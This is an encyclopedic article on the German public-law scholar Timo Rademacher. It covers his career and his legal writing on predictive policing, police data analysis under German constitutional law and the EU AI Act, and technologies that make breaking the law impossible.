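# Timo Rademacher: career and legal work on artificial intelligence, policing and responsibility

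## Career, collaborators and the legal ideas behind his work

Timo Rademacher (born 1984) is a German scholar of public law, the law that governs the state and its dealings with individuals. He holds the chair for public law and the law of new technologies at Leibniz University Hannover. His writing on artificial intelligence covers police use of data analysis and machine learning, technologies that make breaking the law impossible, and who is responsible for what AI systems do. He came to these subjects from European administrative law and analyzes them largely with the concepts of German constitutional law.

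### Education and posts

Rademacher studied law in Heidelberg and in Ferrara, Italy. He then spent three years in Heidelberg as research assistant to Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann, a scholar of administrative law who also supervised his doctorate. At Oxford he took the Magister Juris, a master's degree for lawyers trained outside the common law. Heidelberg's law faculty accepted his doctoral thesis in the summer semester of 2013, and it was published as *Realakte im Rechtsschutzsystem der Europäischen Union*. In the foreword, Rademacher (2014) credits the Oxford scholar Paul Craig with critical questions that showed him why his topic needed a comparison of legal systems. A scholarship from the Fritz Thyssen Foundation supported the work.

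In 2013 he also began his legal traineeship at the Kammergericht, Berlin's highest ordinary court. German law graduates complete this training before their second state examination, so he did not serve there as a judge. EconBiz's entry *Timo Rademacher*, an author record in a German library portal, lists the Kammergericht, Heidelberg, Freiburg and Hannover as affiliations without dates or roles, which leaves his period and post at Freiburg unknown.

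By the end of 2019 Rademacher was assistant professor of public law and new technologies in Hannover, working on a legal framework for the use of big data analytics by German and EU public bodies. The entry *Professor Dr. Timo Rademacher* in the project database of the DFG, Germany's main research funder, gives his present chair but not when he took it up. Neither this entry nor the one in EconBiz mentions a habilitation, the second major thesis that traditionally qualifies a German academic for a chair (a junior professorship can take its place). Both entries are brief, so the omission is only weak evidence that he doesn't have one. They are also a poor guide to his current projects and to what he published in 2025 and 2026. The only publication year in the EconBiz entry is 2021.

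Timo Rademacher is sometimes confused with Lukas Rademacher, whose *Veröffentlichungen* (2022) lists work on private law from the University of Cologne, including a book on English property and contract law. Both have an Oxford Magister Juris, and Lukas has also published with Mohr Siebeck, the publisher of Timo's thesis.

### The doctoral thesis

The thesis, whose title Rademacher's publisher translates as "Factual Conduct and Judicial Review in EU law", concerns a gap in judicial protection against the European Union. Rademacher uses *Realakt*, or factual act, to mean any EU conduct that is not legally binding, such as a public warning, an expert opinion, the transfer of a file or a border operation. The main route to the EU courts is the action for annulment, which the Court of Justice allows only against binding acts. On the prevailing view, EU law lacks the general actions for a declaration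 or for performance that cover all other conduct in German law.

The journalist Hans-Martin Tillack ran into this gap. The EU's anti-fraud office had passed information about him to national prosecutors, and Belgian police searched his home and office. When he challenged the transfer, the EU court dismissed the action because the information did not oblige the prosecutors to do anything. It added that a lack of effective judicial protection could not by itself make an action admissible. Someone in his position could only proceed indirectly through the national courts or claim damages afterwards, and Rademacher describes the latter as an outdated rule of "tolerate and collect".

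He gives two reasons why the gap had become harder to accept. First, the EU had gone from mostly making law to also carrying it out, often through agencies that are not allowed to take binding decisions but dominate some fields in practice. Second, Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights promises an effective remedy to anyone whose rights the EU has violated, and nothing in its wording suggests that the violation must come from a binding act. His examples include food alerts, the public naming of rating agencies that broke the rules, and the Europol information system.

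To close the gap, he compares Germany, England, Switzerland, Austria and France, and finds a shared trend toward judicial review of all public conduct. He draws three models from these countries. Courts can interpret "legal act" more broadly, within limits. The law can give people a right to a formal decision about the factual act, which they can then challenge, as in Switzerland. Or it can let people challenge factual acts directly in court, as in Germany and England. Rademacher then proposes a complete system of protection based mainly on reinterpreting legal actions already in the EU treaties, supported by secondary legislation.

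The book has nothing to do with AI, but one part of it bears on everything he wrote later. Rademacher divides the ways public bodies produce effects into legal, social and physical mechanisms. A binding order works through law, a product warning works through customers' reactions, and a deportation acts physically on a person. Most police data analysis involves no order to anyone, so a lawyer who looked only for binding acts would miss it.

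### *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and its circle

Rademacher's best-known contribution to the AI debate as an editor is *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Wischmeyer and Rademacher, 2020), a collection of sixteen chapters. The editors set out to assess the problems of regulating AI, describe the law that already shapes or restricts it, and recommend policy where the need was most urgent. Their central claim is that AI regulation affects the entire legal system and so concerns every lawyer, not just specialists in a sub-discipline.

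The book's structure follows from that claim. After an opening chapter by Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, five chapters deal with issues common to most AI systems: data protection, personal autonomy, transparency, discrimination and legal personality. The other ten cover particular fields, including social media, financial markets, taxation, healthcare and competition law. Rademacher's own chapter, on law enforcement, is in this second group, titled "Governance of and Through Artificial Intelligence". The title reflects that the state both regulates AI and uses it to regulate others, for example when tax authorities let software select returns for inspection.

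The book appeared at the end of 2019, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The editors could point only to scattered laws: the restriction on automated decisions in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a New York City transparency bill, and the 2017 amendments to the German statutes on cartels and administrative procedure. The book is now more useful for its constitutional groundwork than for its survey of the rules at the time.

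The publisher counts 157 citations and about 94,000 accesses, a wide readership for an academic law book. It also quotes Vinicio Brigante's 2021 review in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, which credited the book with an articulated view of a highly topical subject that was far from exhausted at European or national level. The publisher chose that extract, so it may leave out any criticism the review contained.

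Thomas Wischmeyer, the co-editor, taught at Bielefeld at the time and is now a professor at Humboldt University in Berlin. He works on constitutional and administrative law, with a focus on information technology. His *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge* (Wischmeyer, 2025) lists a habilitation thesis on information security, a long 2018 article on regulating intelligent systems, and a 2019 chapter on predictive policing, the use of data analysis to forecast where crimes may occur or who may be involved. His interests overlap with Rademacher's, and both contributed to *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, a collection edited by Eifert (2020). Wischmeyer wrote on AI and new "architectures of justification", and Rademacher on AI and a new "architecture of responsibility". Rademacher also works on this subject with a group at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences.

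Nikolaus Marsch wrote the chapter on data protection in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He had already edited a 2018 volume on forgotten writings in public law with Wischmeyer and Laura Münkler. Jens-Peter Schneider works on European information law at the University of Freiburg, whose page *Prof. Dr. Jens-Peter Schneider* lists him in the Institute for Media and Information Law. Several of these scholars have ties to Freiburg, whose law faculty also awarded Wischmeyer a prize for his dissertation. There is no documentation that Rademacher held his own Freiburg post at Schneider's institute or that the two published together.

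### The constitutional concepts

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, opens with a catalog of fundamental rights that bind parliament, the administration and the courts as directly applicable law. A person who thinks a public authority has violated one of these rights can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court after exhausting the ordinary courts. The Constitutional Court can strike down statutes. Lawyers examine such a complaint by asking, in order, whether a right protects the conduct in question, whether the state has interfered with it, and whether the interference is justified. An interference violates a right only if it is unjustified, and much everyday police work interferes with people's rights lawfully.

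Under the classical definition, the state **interferes** with a right when it deliberately issues a command that it can enforce. The modern definition covers any state conduct that makes it impossible, or considerably harder, to do what the right protects. In 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court found that government statements calling the Osho movement, a religious community, "destructive" and "pseudo-religious" had violated its members' freedom of religion, even though nobody had forbidden them anything. Rademacher's thesis cites the decision as one of the points from which German lawyers came to see that state conduct can endanger fundamental rights even without a legal command.

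**The need for a statutory basis.** The administration may interfere with rights only where parliament has authorized it by statute. The more serious the interference, the more precisely the statute must state when and for what purpose it is allowed. A good cause or effective technology does not give the police this authority. In March 2008 the Court struck down provisions in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein that let the police automatically scan the number plates of passing cars and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. It did so largely because the provisions did not specify the purpose of the scanning.

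Even a measure authorised by statute must be **proportionate**. It must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary (no milder means would work equally well), and not burden people out of proportion to what it achieves. Suppose the police want to record every conversation outside a railway station to prevent repeated bicycle thefts. The aim is legitimate, and the recordings might help. But a camera trained on the bicycle racks would probably work as well and intrude far less, so the plan fails the necessity test. Even if a camera would not work, the plan would fail the last step, because the confidentiality of thousands of conversations outweighs preventing bicycle theft. Most disputes about surveillance depend on this last step, which also leaves judges the most discretion.

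**Informational self-determination** is the right to decide, in principle, how others disclose and use one's personal data. The Basic Law does not mention this right. The Federal Constitutional Court derived it from human dignity and the free development of personality in a 1983 judgment on a planned national census. It reasoned that automated processing leaves no data trivial, because a harmless detail can become revealing once someone combines it with others. An official who links an address to a list of clinic appointments and a membership file, for example, may learn much more than from the address alone. The Court let the census go ahead but stopped, among other things, a plan to use the answers to correct the local registers of residents.

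Collecting, storing, comparing and passing on data can each count as a separate interference with this right, but where the interference starts has been controversial. In its 2008 number-plate decision, the Court saw no interference if the scanner found no match and the plate was deleted at once. In December 2018 it abandoned that position and held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the police compare, even if there is no match. The change matters a great deal for automated policing because the use of a system that checks everyone must now be justified toward all of them, even if it reports almost no one.

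The **chilling effect** is the idea that people may refrain from lawful conduct because they feel watched. In the standard example, from the census judgment, someone who expects the authorities to register attendance at a political meeting may stay at home. The Court regarded this as harming democracy as well as the individual, because a free society depends on citizens who take part. The evidence that people actually behave this way is rather weak, and courts mostly assume that they do.

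**Scatter range** (*Streubreite*) is the extent to which a measure affects people who gave no cause for it. If a motorway scanner reads 20,000 plates in a day and finds four stolen cars, it has also checked 19,996 drivers who were under no suspicion. A wide scatter range makes an interference weigh more heavily in the proportionality test. The Court has linked scatter range to the chilling effect, reasoning that measures with a wide reach add to the risk of abuse and to a general sense of being monitored.

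Both ideas developed around investigative methods that affected many people to find a few. More accurate technology could mean that fewer innocent people are stopped, questioned or recorded in a file. Rademacher argued as early as 2017 that the privacy objection to surveillance weakens as monitoring technologies become more specific.

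## Police use of data analysis and artificial intelligence

That argument comes from *Predictive Policing im deutschen Polizeirecht* (Rademacher 2017), a 51-page article in the *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, a leading German journal of public law. The article examines whether German law lets the police act on statistical forecasts. Rademacher returned to the subject in the 2020 collection by Wischmeyer and Rademacher. His chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement", covers any software that detects suspicious activity on its own.

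### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

Predictive policing uses digital tools to calculate statistical forecasts. According to a German briefing paper, *Predictive Policing* (2016), these forecasts can concern offenses, offenders or places. In a survey of American police departments, 70% already reported using such tools. German forces began to use them more widely in 2014.

Forecasts about places mostly deal with burglary. A burglar who has succeeded in one street often returns to the area within days, so a program can use the dates, locations and methods of recent break-ins, without any names, to mark districts for extra patrols. Residents of a marked district see more police cars, but nobody has assessed them individually. Their rights become relevant once officers treat being in the district as a reason to stop someone.

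Police make forecasts about people either by rating individuals or by searching a large group for those who fit a pattern. Rademacher's main example is the German passenger data act (*Fluggastdatengesetz*), under which airlines send booking data to the Federal Criminal Police Office. The office compares the data with patterns meant to identify terrorists and serious offenders. Every such comparison uses personal data and therefore affects the right to informational self-determination. If the pattern relies on origin or religion, the constitutional ban on discrimination is also relevant.

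### What a pattern match allows the police to do

Rademacher compares predictive policing software with ordinary detective work. Human investigators also reason from the past. For example, an officer who has caught several pickpockets at the same escalator will watch the next person who loiters there. Software does this faster and with far more data, but it cannot consider anything missing from that data. Rademacher concludes that the similarities justify using predictive policing, while the differences require caution.

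He bases that caution on a distinction in German police law between measures that investigate a possible danger and measures that remove one. A pattern match may prompt further investigation by a human, but it can't by itself justify a final decision against someone. Under the passenger data act, for example, officers could check a matching traveler against other records, but the match alone would not justify stopping that person from flying.

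How far the investigation may go depends on how specific and how reliable the pattern is. A pattern is more specific the fewer people it selects, and more reliable the more often it selects them correctly. A pattern that selects 3 passengers out of 10,000 is very specific, but it is useless if all three are harmless. The police must also be able to rule out unqualified reliance on criteria such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

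The main legal obstacle was the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 decision on dragnet searches. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, German police collected data from universities, registration offices and other bodies to look for terrorist "sleepers". North Rhine-Westphalia alone gathered about 5.2 million records, and the search exposed no sleepers. The Court held that the police may run such a search only when there is a concrete danger to a very important interest, such as a person's life. Rademacher reads the decision as effectively forbidding dragnets, but not predictive policing that is specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.

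This is the most contestable step in the article, because the newer software, like a dragnet, has to process everyone's data to produce a shortlist. A precise pattern does direct suspicion at fewer people, and the 2006 decision relied heavily on scatter range.

Rademacher argues that there are good reasons to oppose comprehensive surveillance even if it is almost perfect, and he develops criteria to prevent a gradual slide towards it. When he applies them to the passenger data act, the results are ambivalent. The act requires the police to design patterns that match as few people as possible, excludes sensitive characteristics as search criteria and requires a human to check each match. But it also covers almost everyone who flies into or out of Germany, without any suspicion against them.

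Rademacher is more favorable to the technology in the 2020 chapter. He wants legislators and police to consider using software where it detects suspicious activity better than human officers ever could. He thinks the German Constitutional Court, the European Court of Justice and the US Supreme Court have all failed to give them clear guidance. His own guidance includes rules that keep humans accountable and a democratic decision on whether to preserve some freedom to disobey the law.

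### What greater accuracy changes

Rademacher thinks the privacy objection, roughly that what a person does is nobody else's business, is getting weaker. If a machine discards harmless people's data before any official sees it, those people have less to object to.

Rademacher is also skeptical of arguments based on the fear that individual officials or, in the extreme case, a future totalitarian government will misuse data. He sees this fear as a diffuse mistrust that necessarily remains abstract in a functioning democracy, and he points to technical ways of reducing it, such as video systems that anonymize people and lift the anonymity only when necessary. But some of the mistrust is concrete. In August 2018 someone used a computer at a Frankfurt police station to look up the lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız without an official reason, and she then received threats containing private details about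 her family. More accurate software would not have prevented this, though access controls and logs might have.

In a hypothetical example that is not Rademacher's, a camera system scans 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted. It detects 90% of the wanted people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. The police receive 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly 11 out of 12 alarms are false.

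The scatter range is much wider, since the system has scanned 99,990 people who are not wanted. If engineers then reduced the false alarm rate to 0.001%, police would check only about one innocent person, and nine out of ten alarms would be correct. That would be much better for the other 99, who would no longer be checked, and it supports Rademacher's point about specificity. But the system would still scan the same number of people, and since the 2018 number-plate decision it has been hard to argue that a scan without a match does not count.

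The example also shows why the police may need stricter rules for a central system than for a patrol officer. An officer with the same 0.1% error rate who looks at 1,000 faces during a shift will wrongly stop about one person. Different officers also make different mistakes, whereas a central system may flag the same lookalike at every station. Rademacher makes the point about scale in his essay in the collection edited by Eifert. He argues that even if facial recognition works almost as well as human recognition, it does not follow that the police may use it under the standards that apply to an officer on patrol.

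### Could software make policing less discriminatory?

The 2020 chapter recommends using AI, where possible, to overcome the discrimination that has affected human policing in some countries for decades. This recommendation has some merit. An officer who chooses whom to check at a station may go by skin color, perhaps without realizing it. A match with a photograph of a wanted person gives the officer a different reason for the stop. Researchers can also test software on thousands of faces from different groups, which they can't do with an officer's intuition.

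But Rademacher's essay in Eifert contains a serious argument against his own suggestion. Digital systems usually learn from past data, he writes, citing his own law enforcement chapter, so they tend to reproduce past patterns and project them onto the people who use them. In policing, this effect can reinforce itself. If officers search one neighborhood twice as often as another with the same level of drug use, they will record about twice as many offenses there. A model trained on those records will recommend more patrols in that neighborhood, and the patrols will produce more records that seem to confirm the model. Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because an address or a first name can serve as a substitute.

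Whether the suggestion works therefore depends on where the data come from. Burglary reports mostly come from victims, so they reflect police habits less than records of stops and arrests do. A list of wanted people is in between, because the camera may compare every face in the same way, but earlier police decisions determined who is on the list. Facial recognition can also make more mistakes with some groups, in which case those groups will face most of the false alarms.

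In 2017, Rademacher set the condition that the police rule out unqualified reliance on discriminatory criteria. This is too weak if it only means removing those criteria from the search, as he seems to recognize in the later essay. He writes there that developers generally need data that include the sensitive characteristics, in as representative a form as possible, to prevent discriminatory effects. He describes this as a paradigm shift in anti-discrimination law, away from the principle that a person's skin color is nobody else's business. Groups with good reason to distrust the police would have to let someone record their ethnicity or religion so that others could check the system for bias. He mentions synthetic training data as an alternative that better protects privacy.

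Statewatch, a civil liberties organization, expects the "security AI" the EU is building to reinforce existing discrimination in policing, the opposite of what Rademacher hopes for. Neither prediction is a substitute for comparing the stops a particular system causes with those officers made before they used it.

### Opaque tools and foreseeable powers

Another objection, which applies even to a perfectly unbiased system, concerns the rule of law. The European Court of Human Rights requires the law behind a police power to be accessible, clear and foreseeable, and to limit official discretion. Naarttijärvi (2019), in *Legality and Democratic Deliberation in Black Box Policing*, argues that opaque technology can undermine these requirements even if the statute is well drafted. The law's effect on a person now also depends on code, data and assumptions that citizens and legislators may be unable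 to foresee.

Some of his examples involve no AI. An IMSI catcher imitates a mobile phone mast and captures information about nearby devices. Police who use one no longer need a telephone company's cooperation, so they have less need for a law compelling it. Swedish police had used IMSI catchers since at least 2005 without a legal mandate. Data mining has a subtler effect, because it uses old data in ways that legislators did not consider when they allowed the police to collect it. The police may then act on a strong correlation without knowing why it exists.

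A tool can be very reliable without anyone being able to foresee whom it will select, which is a problem for Rademacher's reliance on specificity and reliability. In his essay in Eifert, he leaves open whether the law should accept decisions that work well in general but no human can explain in individual cases. He suggests in a footnote that the administrative duty to give reasons might be satisfied by "because computer said so and got it right in 95% of test cases".

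That does not adequately answer Naarttijärvi, because it gives people a reason only afterwards, and foreseeability concerns what they could have known beforehand. A general success rate also says little about whether a particular alarm is correct. The camera system above correctly classified 99.9% of passers-by, yet most of its alarms were wrong. Rademacher's 2017 rule that a match may only start an investigation is a better answer, because officers then need independent grounds for anything more serious. Even so, being questioned or searched is already a burden on the person.

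The European Court of Justice took opacity more seriously in its 2022 ruling on the EU's passenger data directive, which covers the field Rademacher had used to test his own criteria. It held that the directive requires criteria set in advance, which excludes machine learning systems that can change those criteria without human intervention, however accurate they are. One of its reasons was that people might be unable to challenge a match if nobody could explain it.

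### The 2023 judgment and the EU AI Act

On February 16, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court found the main provisions of laws in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional. Both laws let the police link and analyze large amounts of stored data automatically. The Court accepted that automated analysis can help the police deal with growing volumes of data, and did not reject it as such. But it held that linking data interferes with rights separately from collecting the data, because the analysis can produce new and intimate knowledge about a person.

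How serious the interference is depends on the type and amount of data and on the methods the law allows. Open-ended searches, self-learning systems and automated assessments of how dangerous someone is make it more serious. If a law allows serious interference, it must require at least a sufficiently specific danger to a particularly important interest. Milder forms of analysis can have lower thresholds, provided the legislature itself sets the essential limits. These criteria have since become a checklist for assessing police bills. In an opinion for Berlin's parliament, for example, the public-law scholar Jonas Botta deals separately with the complexity of the data matching, the openness of the search and the type of results.

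Like Rademacher, the Court accepts that police data analysis can be lawful and that the conditions should vary with the tool. Rademacher considers the technology's use easier to justify when the patterns are more specific and reliable, but the Court is also concerned about accurate results, because a correct profile of someone's contacts and movements can be more intrusive than a mistaken one.

Hesse has since revised its law, and a challenge to the new version is before the Court. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) submitted an opinion in that case for the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association. The opinion, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, addresses open-ended methods, vague rules and whether anyone can audit the system.

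The EU's AI Act adds restrictions that apply regardless of German constitutional law. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime remain legal, and the ban does not target forecasts about places. The Act is stricter than Rademacher's 2017 position that a sufficiently good pattern could start an investigation, because it forbids predictions based purely on profiles even for that purpose.

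The Act also bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces. It makes exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. These uses still require a national law and, except in urgent cases, prior authorization from a court or an independent authority.

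Many other police systems count as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including law enforcement. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The postponement did not cover the bans on police uses described above.

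### The police bills of 2026

German governments are trying to give the police more of these tools. According to the Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung*, a joint statement by several associations, two federal draft laws would allow the police to analyze data automatically and to compare people's biometric data with publicly available internet data. The civil rights organization Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) considers the drafts largely unconstitutional. Digitalcourage (2026), a digital rights group, objects to similar plans in Thuringia, which also include AI analysis of people's behavior on video.

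In Lower Saxony, the home state of Rademacher's university, parliament first debated a police bill in November 2025. The bill combines four powers: video surveillance that detects dangerous situations or patterns of behavior, real-time biometric identification, retrospective biometric comparison with internet data, and automated data analysis. At a committee hearing on February 26, 2026, the state's data protection commissioner, Denis Lehmkemper, accepted that the police need modern tools but criticized all four provisions (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Niederschrift über die 98. öffentliche Sitzung*, 2026).

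Lehmkemper criticized real-time identification for affecting too many uninvolved people. The bill's supporting explanation presents the power as a help in targeted searches, but the system first captures everyone who comes into view of the cameras. He also found the geographical limits ineffective and warned against switching on cameras in the Oldenburg area to look for someone in Göttingen, on the other side of the state. On video surveillance, the interior ministry argued that detecting behavior involves no personal data. Lehmkemper disagreed, since the software evaluates the detailed movements of many uninvolved people before discarding them. Rademacher's argument about specificity does not support the ministry either. Specificity affects how easily the state can justify the monitoring, but the state must still justify it.

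Lehmkemper linked the internet comparison to the case of Daniela Klette, a long-sought terrorism suspect whom a journalist had apparently identified with AI tools that are not legal in the EU. He understood why the police want this capability but knew of no system they could lawfully operate. One difficulty is that the AI Act bans untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

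The data analysis provision again raises the questions from the 2023 judgment. It would let the police search by person or object through information they now store by case, and the bill does not make clear whether this includes witnesses and victims. Lehmkemper also objected to the routine inclusion of telecommunications data and to a two-year storage period. The state government has said it will not use software from the American company Palantir, but he pointed out that the provision would allow it. He added that the AI Act applies to the bill's "self-learning systems" because they are AI systems.

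Rademacher does not appear to have testified. The parliament's *Kurzbericht Ausschuss für Inneres und Sport* (2026) for the February hearing lists the universities and police colleges that took part, and Leibniz University Hannover is not among them. The university is also not listed in the *Kurzbericht Ausschuss für Inneres und Sport* (2026) for March 12, when the same committee heard Palantir, the Frankfurt police and others on a separate motion about real-time data analysis. The lists cover only oral evidence, so he may have sent a written opinion, but there is no record of him taking a position on the bill.

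## Technology that makes breaking the law impossible

The systems in the police bills detect suspicious conduct so that an officer can respond, but other technology prevents the unlawful act without an officer. Rademacher examined this second kind in a 2019 article in the *JuristenZeitung*, a leading German law journal, on whether we may make it impossible to act unlawfully. An English translation, *Of New Technologies and Old Laws: Do We Need a Right to Violate the Law?*, appeared in the *European Journal for Security Research* in 2020. It mainly discusses German law, though Rademacher thinks the argument also applies, with adjustments, to the case law of the European Court of Justice.

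Rademacher thinks the established constitutional arguments against such technology are becoming weaker as AI becomes more powerful. He wants a new argument that would still allow the law to restrict such technology.

### Prevention instead of punishment

Rademacher calls these technologies "impossibility structures". The term comes from Michael Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), and Rich credits his fellow American law professor Edward Cheng with suggesting it. Cheng had described much the same kind of regulation in 2006.

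Rich defines an impossibility structure as government action that aims to make prohibited conduct effectively impossible. The government must impose it, so a homeowner's window bars don't count. It must prevent the conduct, not just make it risky or expensive. And it must apply to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is likely to offend. A law that requires an ignition lock in every new car creates an impossibility structure, while a judge's order that a convicted drunk driver install one is ordinary crime control.

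A speed camera enforces the limit through surveillance and punishment. Even if it catches every speeding driver, drivers can still choose to speed and pay the fine. A car that detects the limit and cuts its own engine power takes that choice away. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, describes this as the difference between rules about what people ought to do and technology that determines what they can do.

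An upload filter does the same for online speech. It compares a video with a database of protected works and blocks a match before anyone can see it. Without the filter, the video would appear, the rights holder would complain, and the platform or a court would decide whether it had to come down.

A filter that a platform uses only to enforce its own house rules falls outside Rich's definition, but one used under indirect pressure from the state can fall within it. The European Commission's 2016 proposal for a copyright directive named content recognition technologies as an example of what platforms should use. The final directive of 2019 dropped the phrase and ruled out a general monitoring obligation. Rademacher left open whether this would prevent upload filters. It did not, and in 2022 the European Court of Justice accepted that large platforms could hardly meet their duties under the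 directive without automatic filtering.

German road traffic law requires automated driving functions to be capable of obeying traffic rules, but the driver must be able to override them or switch them off at any time. Rademacher reads this as ruling out impossibility structures in cars for now. *Create Law or Facts?* (Gless and Silverman 2023) sorts smart compliance systems in cars by how far they intervene in the driving, beginning with systems that only nudge the driver. The speed assistance that the EU has required in all new cars since July 2024 is one of these milder systems, because drivers can override it.

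### Why accuracy weakens the usual objections

A common objection to enforcement technology is the chilling effect, the idea that people who feel watched also give up lawful conduct. Rademacher notes that the Federal Constitutional Court did not explicitly mention this effect for the first time in its second number-plate decision, of December 18, 2018, but he doubts that the Court meant to abandon it.

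The objection has less force here. If a speed-limited car compares its speed with the limit and stores nothing, for example, no official receives a record to misuse. Drivers may resent the device, but they have little reason to fear that it will report them. The objection is stronger if the car sends its location to the authorities.

The other objection concerns scatter range, or how many uninvolved people a measure affects. It works well against a crude upload filter, which may recognize ten seconds of a film but not the parody or review they are part of, and so block people who have done nothing wrong. The European Court of Justice held in 2022 that a filter which cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. But a better filter would meet that requirement, and for most users the objection would then disappear, except for the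 burden of the check itself.

A third objection was that machines can't apply law because law depends on context. German criminal law, for example, can justify an otherwise illegal act that averts a danger, provided the act is an appropriate means of doing so. A driver speeding to get a dying passenger to hospital might rely on this rule, but a fixed speed limiter can't apply it. Rademacher accepts that the objection was plausible against older software built on strict logic. He thinks it is weaker against neural networks, which can take context into account but are less transparent.

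Some proposals go further and would adapt the rule itself to each person. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther 2026) discusses "microdirectives", a concept the legal scholars Casey and Niblett developed in 2017. In their example, a driver with twelve years' experience receives a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. A car that enforced such limits would be much less rigid than one that applied the same limit to everyone.

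This part of Rademacher's argument is convincing as a prediction about averages, but weaker for emergencies, because a car may be unable to verify what the driver knows. Mistakes are also harder to correct. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of a man caught by a speed camera while driving his wife, who is about to give birth. A court can cancel the fine afterwards, but it couldn't give back the time lost if the car had refused to go faster.

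### Why a freedom to break the law is hard to ground

Even if the technology works almost perfectly, records nothing and blocks only unlawful acts, the person it stops might still object that it takes away a choice.

That complaint has little support in existing law. Rich finds no legal "right to commit crime" in the United States, so a person who can no longer commit one would almost certainly get no help from a court. The difficulty is similar in Germany, where the Basic Law protects a general freedom of action only within the constitutional order. If the speed limit is a proportionate restriction, drivers will struggle to explain which protected freedom they lose when the car enforces it.

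Many people nevertheless feel that they should have what Rich calls a "sporting chance" of getting away with minor offenses. Some American jurisdictions have banned red-light cameras. In the 1970s the US road safety agency required new cars to have a device that prevented them from starting unless the driver wore a seatbelt, but Congress forbade such requirements after a public outcry. These episodes are evidence of that feeling, and legislators can act on it. A constitutional court needs a better reason to overrule legislators who choose not to.

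One can also argue that society benefits from some disobedience. According to Rich, the drawbacks of impossibility structures include preventing the occasional beneficial crime and stifling discussion of the underlying rules. Rademacher cites the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote about "useful illegality" in organizations, and the legal scholar Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, who holds that a norm's effectiveness depends on people's willingness to comply. But a benefit to society doesn't automatically give an individual a claim against the state. Rademacher agrees with Wischmeyer that many of the harmful side effects of new surveillance technology are hard to express in strictly legal terms. Cheng even suggests putting less emphasis on individual rights and more on social welfare, since the freedom to break the law reduces other people's freedom.

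### What the right to violate the law would protect

Rademacher calls the right to violate the law a "search term", which is more modest than the title suggests. Lawyers would use it to look for limits on technology that forces people to comply, so that courts and legislators can restrict that technology effectively and by stated criteria. A driver with such a right could still be fined for speeding, but the state would need a special justification for using technology to make speeding impossible.

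Rademacher finds a model in American case law on police surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed the car for four weeks. The majority of the US Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that attaching the device was a physical intrusion. Justice Samuel Alito reached the same result for a different reason. Before computers, he reasoned, tracking someone for so long was difficult and expensive, so people could expect the police to do it rarely. That practical limit had protected privacy without a law. Once cheap technology removed it, the courts had to decide whether to replace it with a legal one.

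The majority did not adopt Alito's reasoning in *Jones*, but it did in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant based on probable cause, and the Court held that they had needed one. Rademacher notes that the ruling probably departed from earlier doctrine. He finds a similar idea in the German Constitutional Court's older decisions on dragnet searches and number plates, where the court treated an interference as more serious when police methods acquired a new quality.

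The analogy with impossibility structures is incomplete because both American cases concerned what the police could learn about a person's whole life, including its lawful parts. The speed-limited car doesn't reveal that information, and Alito did not suggest that the old difficulty of catching criminals was valuable in itself. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, an article in the *Connecticut Law Review*, describes the remaining gap in US law. If technology can find contraband in a bedroom drawer without anyone searching the room, the government could detect and punish every violation without infringing the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

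The second number-plate decision, on Bavaria's police law, comes closer to the argument Rademacher needs. The Court reasoned that in a free society people can generally move around without accounting to the state for their honesty. Rademacher stresses that this differs from the older chilling-effect argument, which depended on how people react to surveillance, something researchers can test and better technology can change. The new argument concerns how the state may treat people who have given it no reason for suspicion, and it still applies if the scanner never makes a mistake and nobody changes their behavior.

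The decision also suggests criteria for judging such technology. A check generally needs a sufficiently specific and objective reason and must protect interests of considerable weight. The Court made an exception for checks connected with dangerous or risky activities, such as traffic checks, because the activity itself is the reason. By this standard, the speed-limited car would be fairly easy to justify, since driving fast endangers others. An upload filter would be harder to justify, because posting a video is not dangerous in the same way.

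The Basic Law's ban on censorship supports the same distinction. The state may not require approval before publication, even though some of what people publish will be illegal. Rademacher notes that a court may still stop a particular publication by injunction, which he compares to a spot check. German law already leaves people some practical room to break the law here and deals with violations individually.

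Still, the 2018 decision interprets the right to informational self-determination, so it applies most clearly where the state processes personal data. A speed limiter that works entirely inside the car may involve no such processing. To use the decision against such a limiter, a court would have to extend the idea from people who must prove their honesty to people who have no opportunity to be dishonest.

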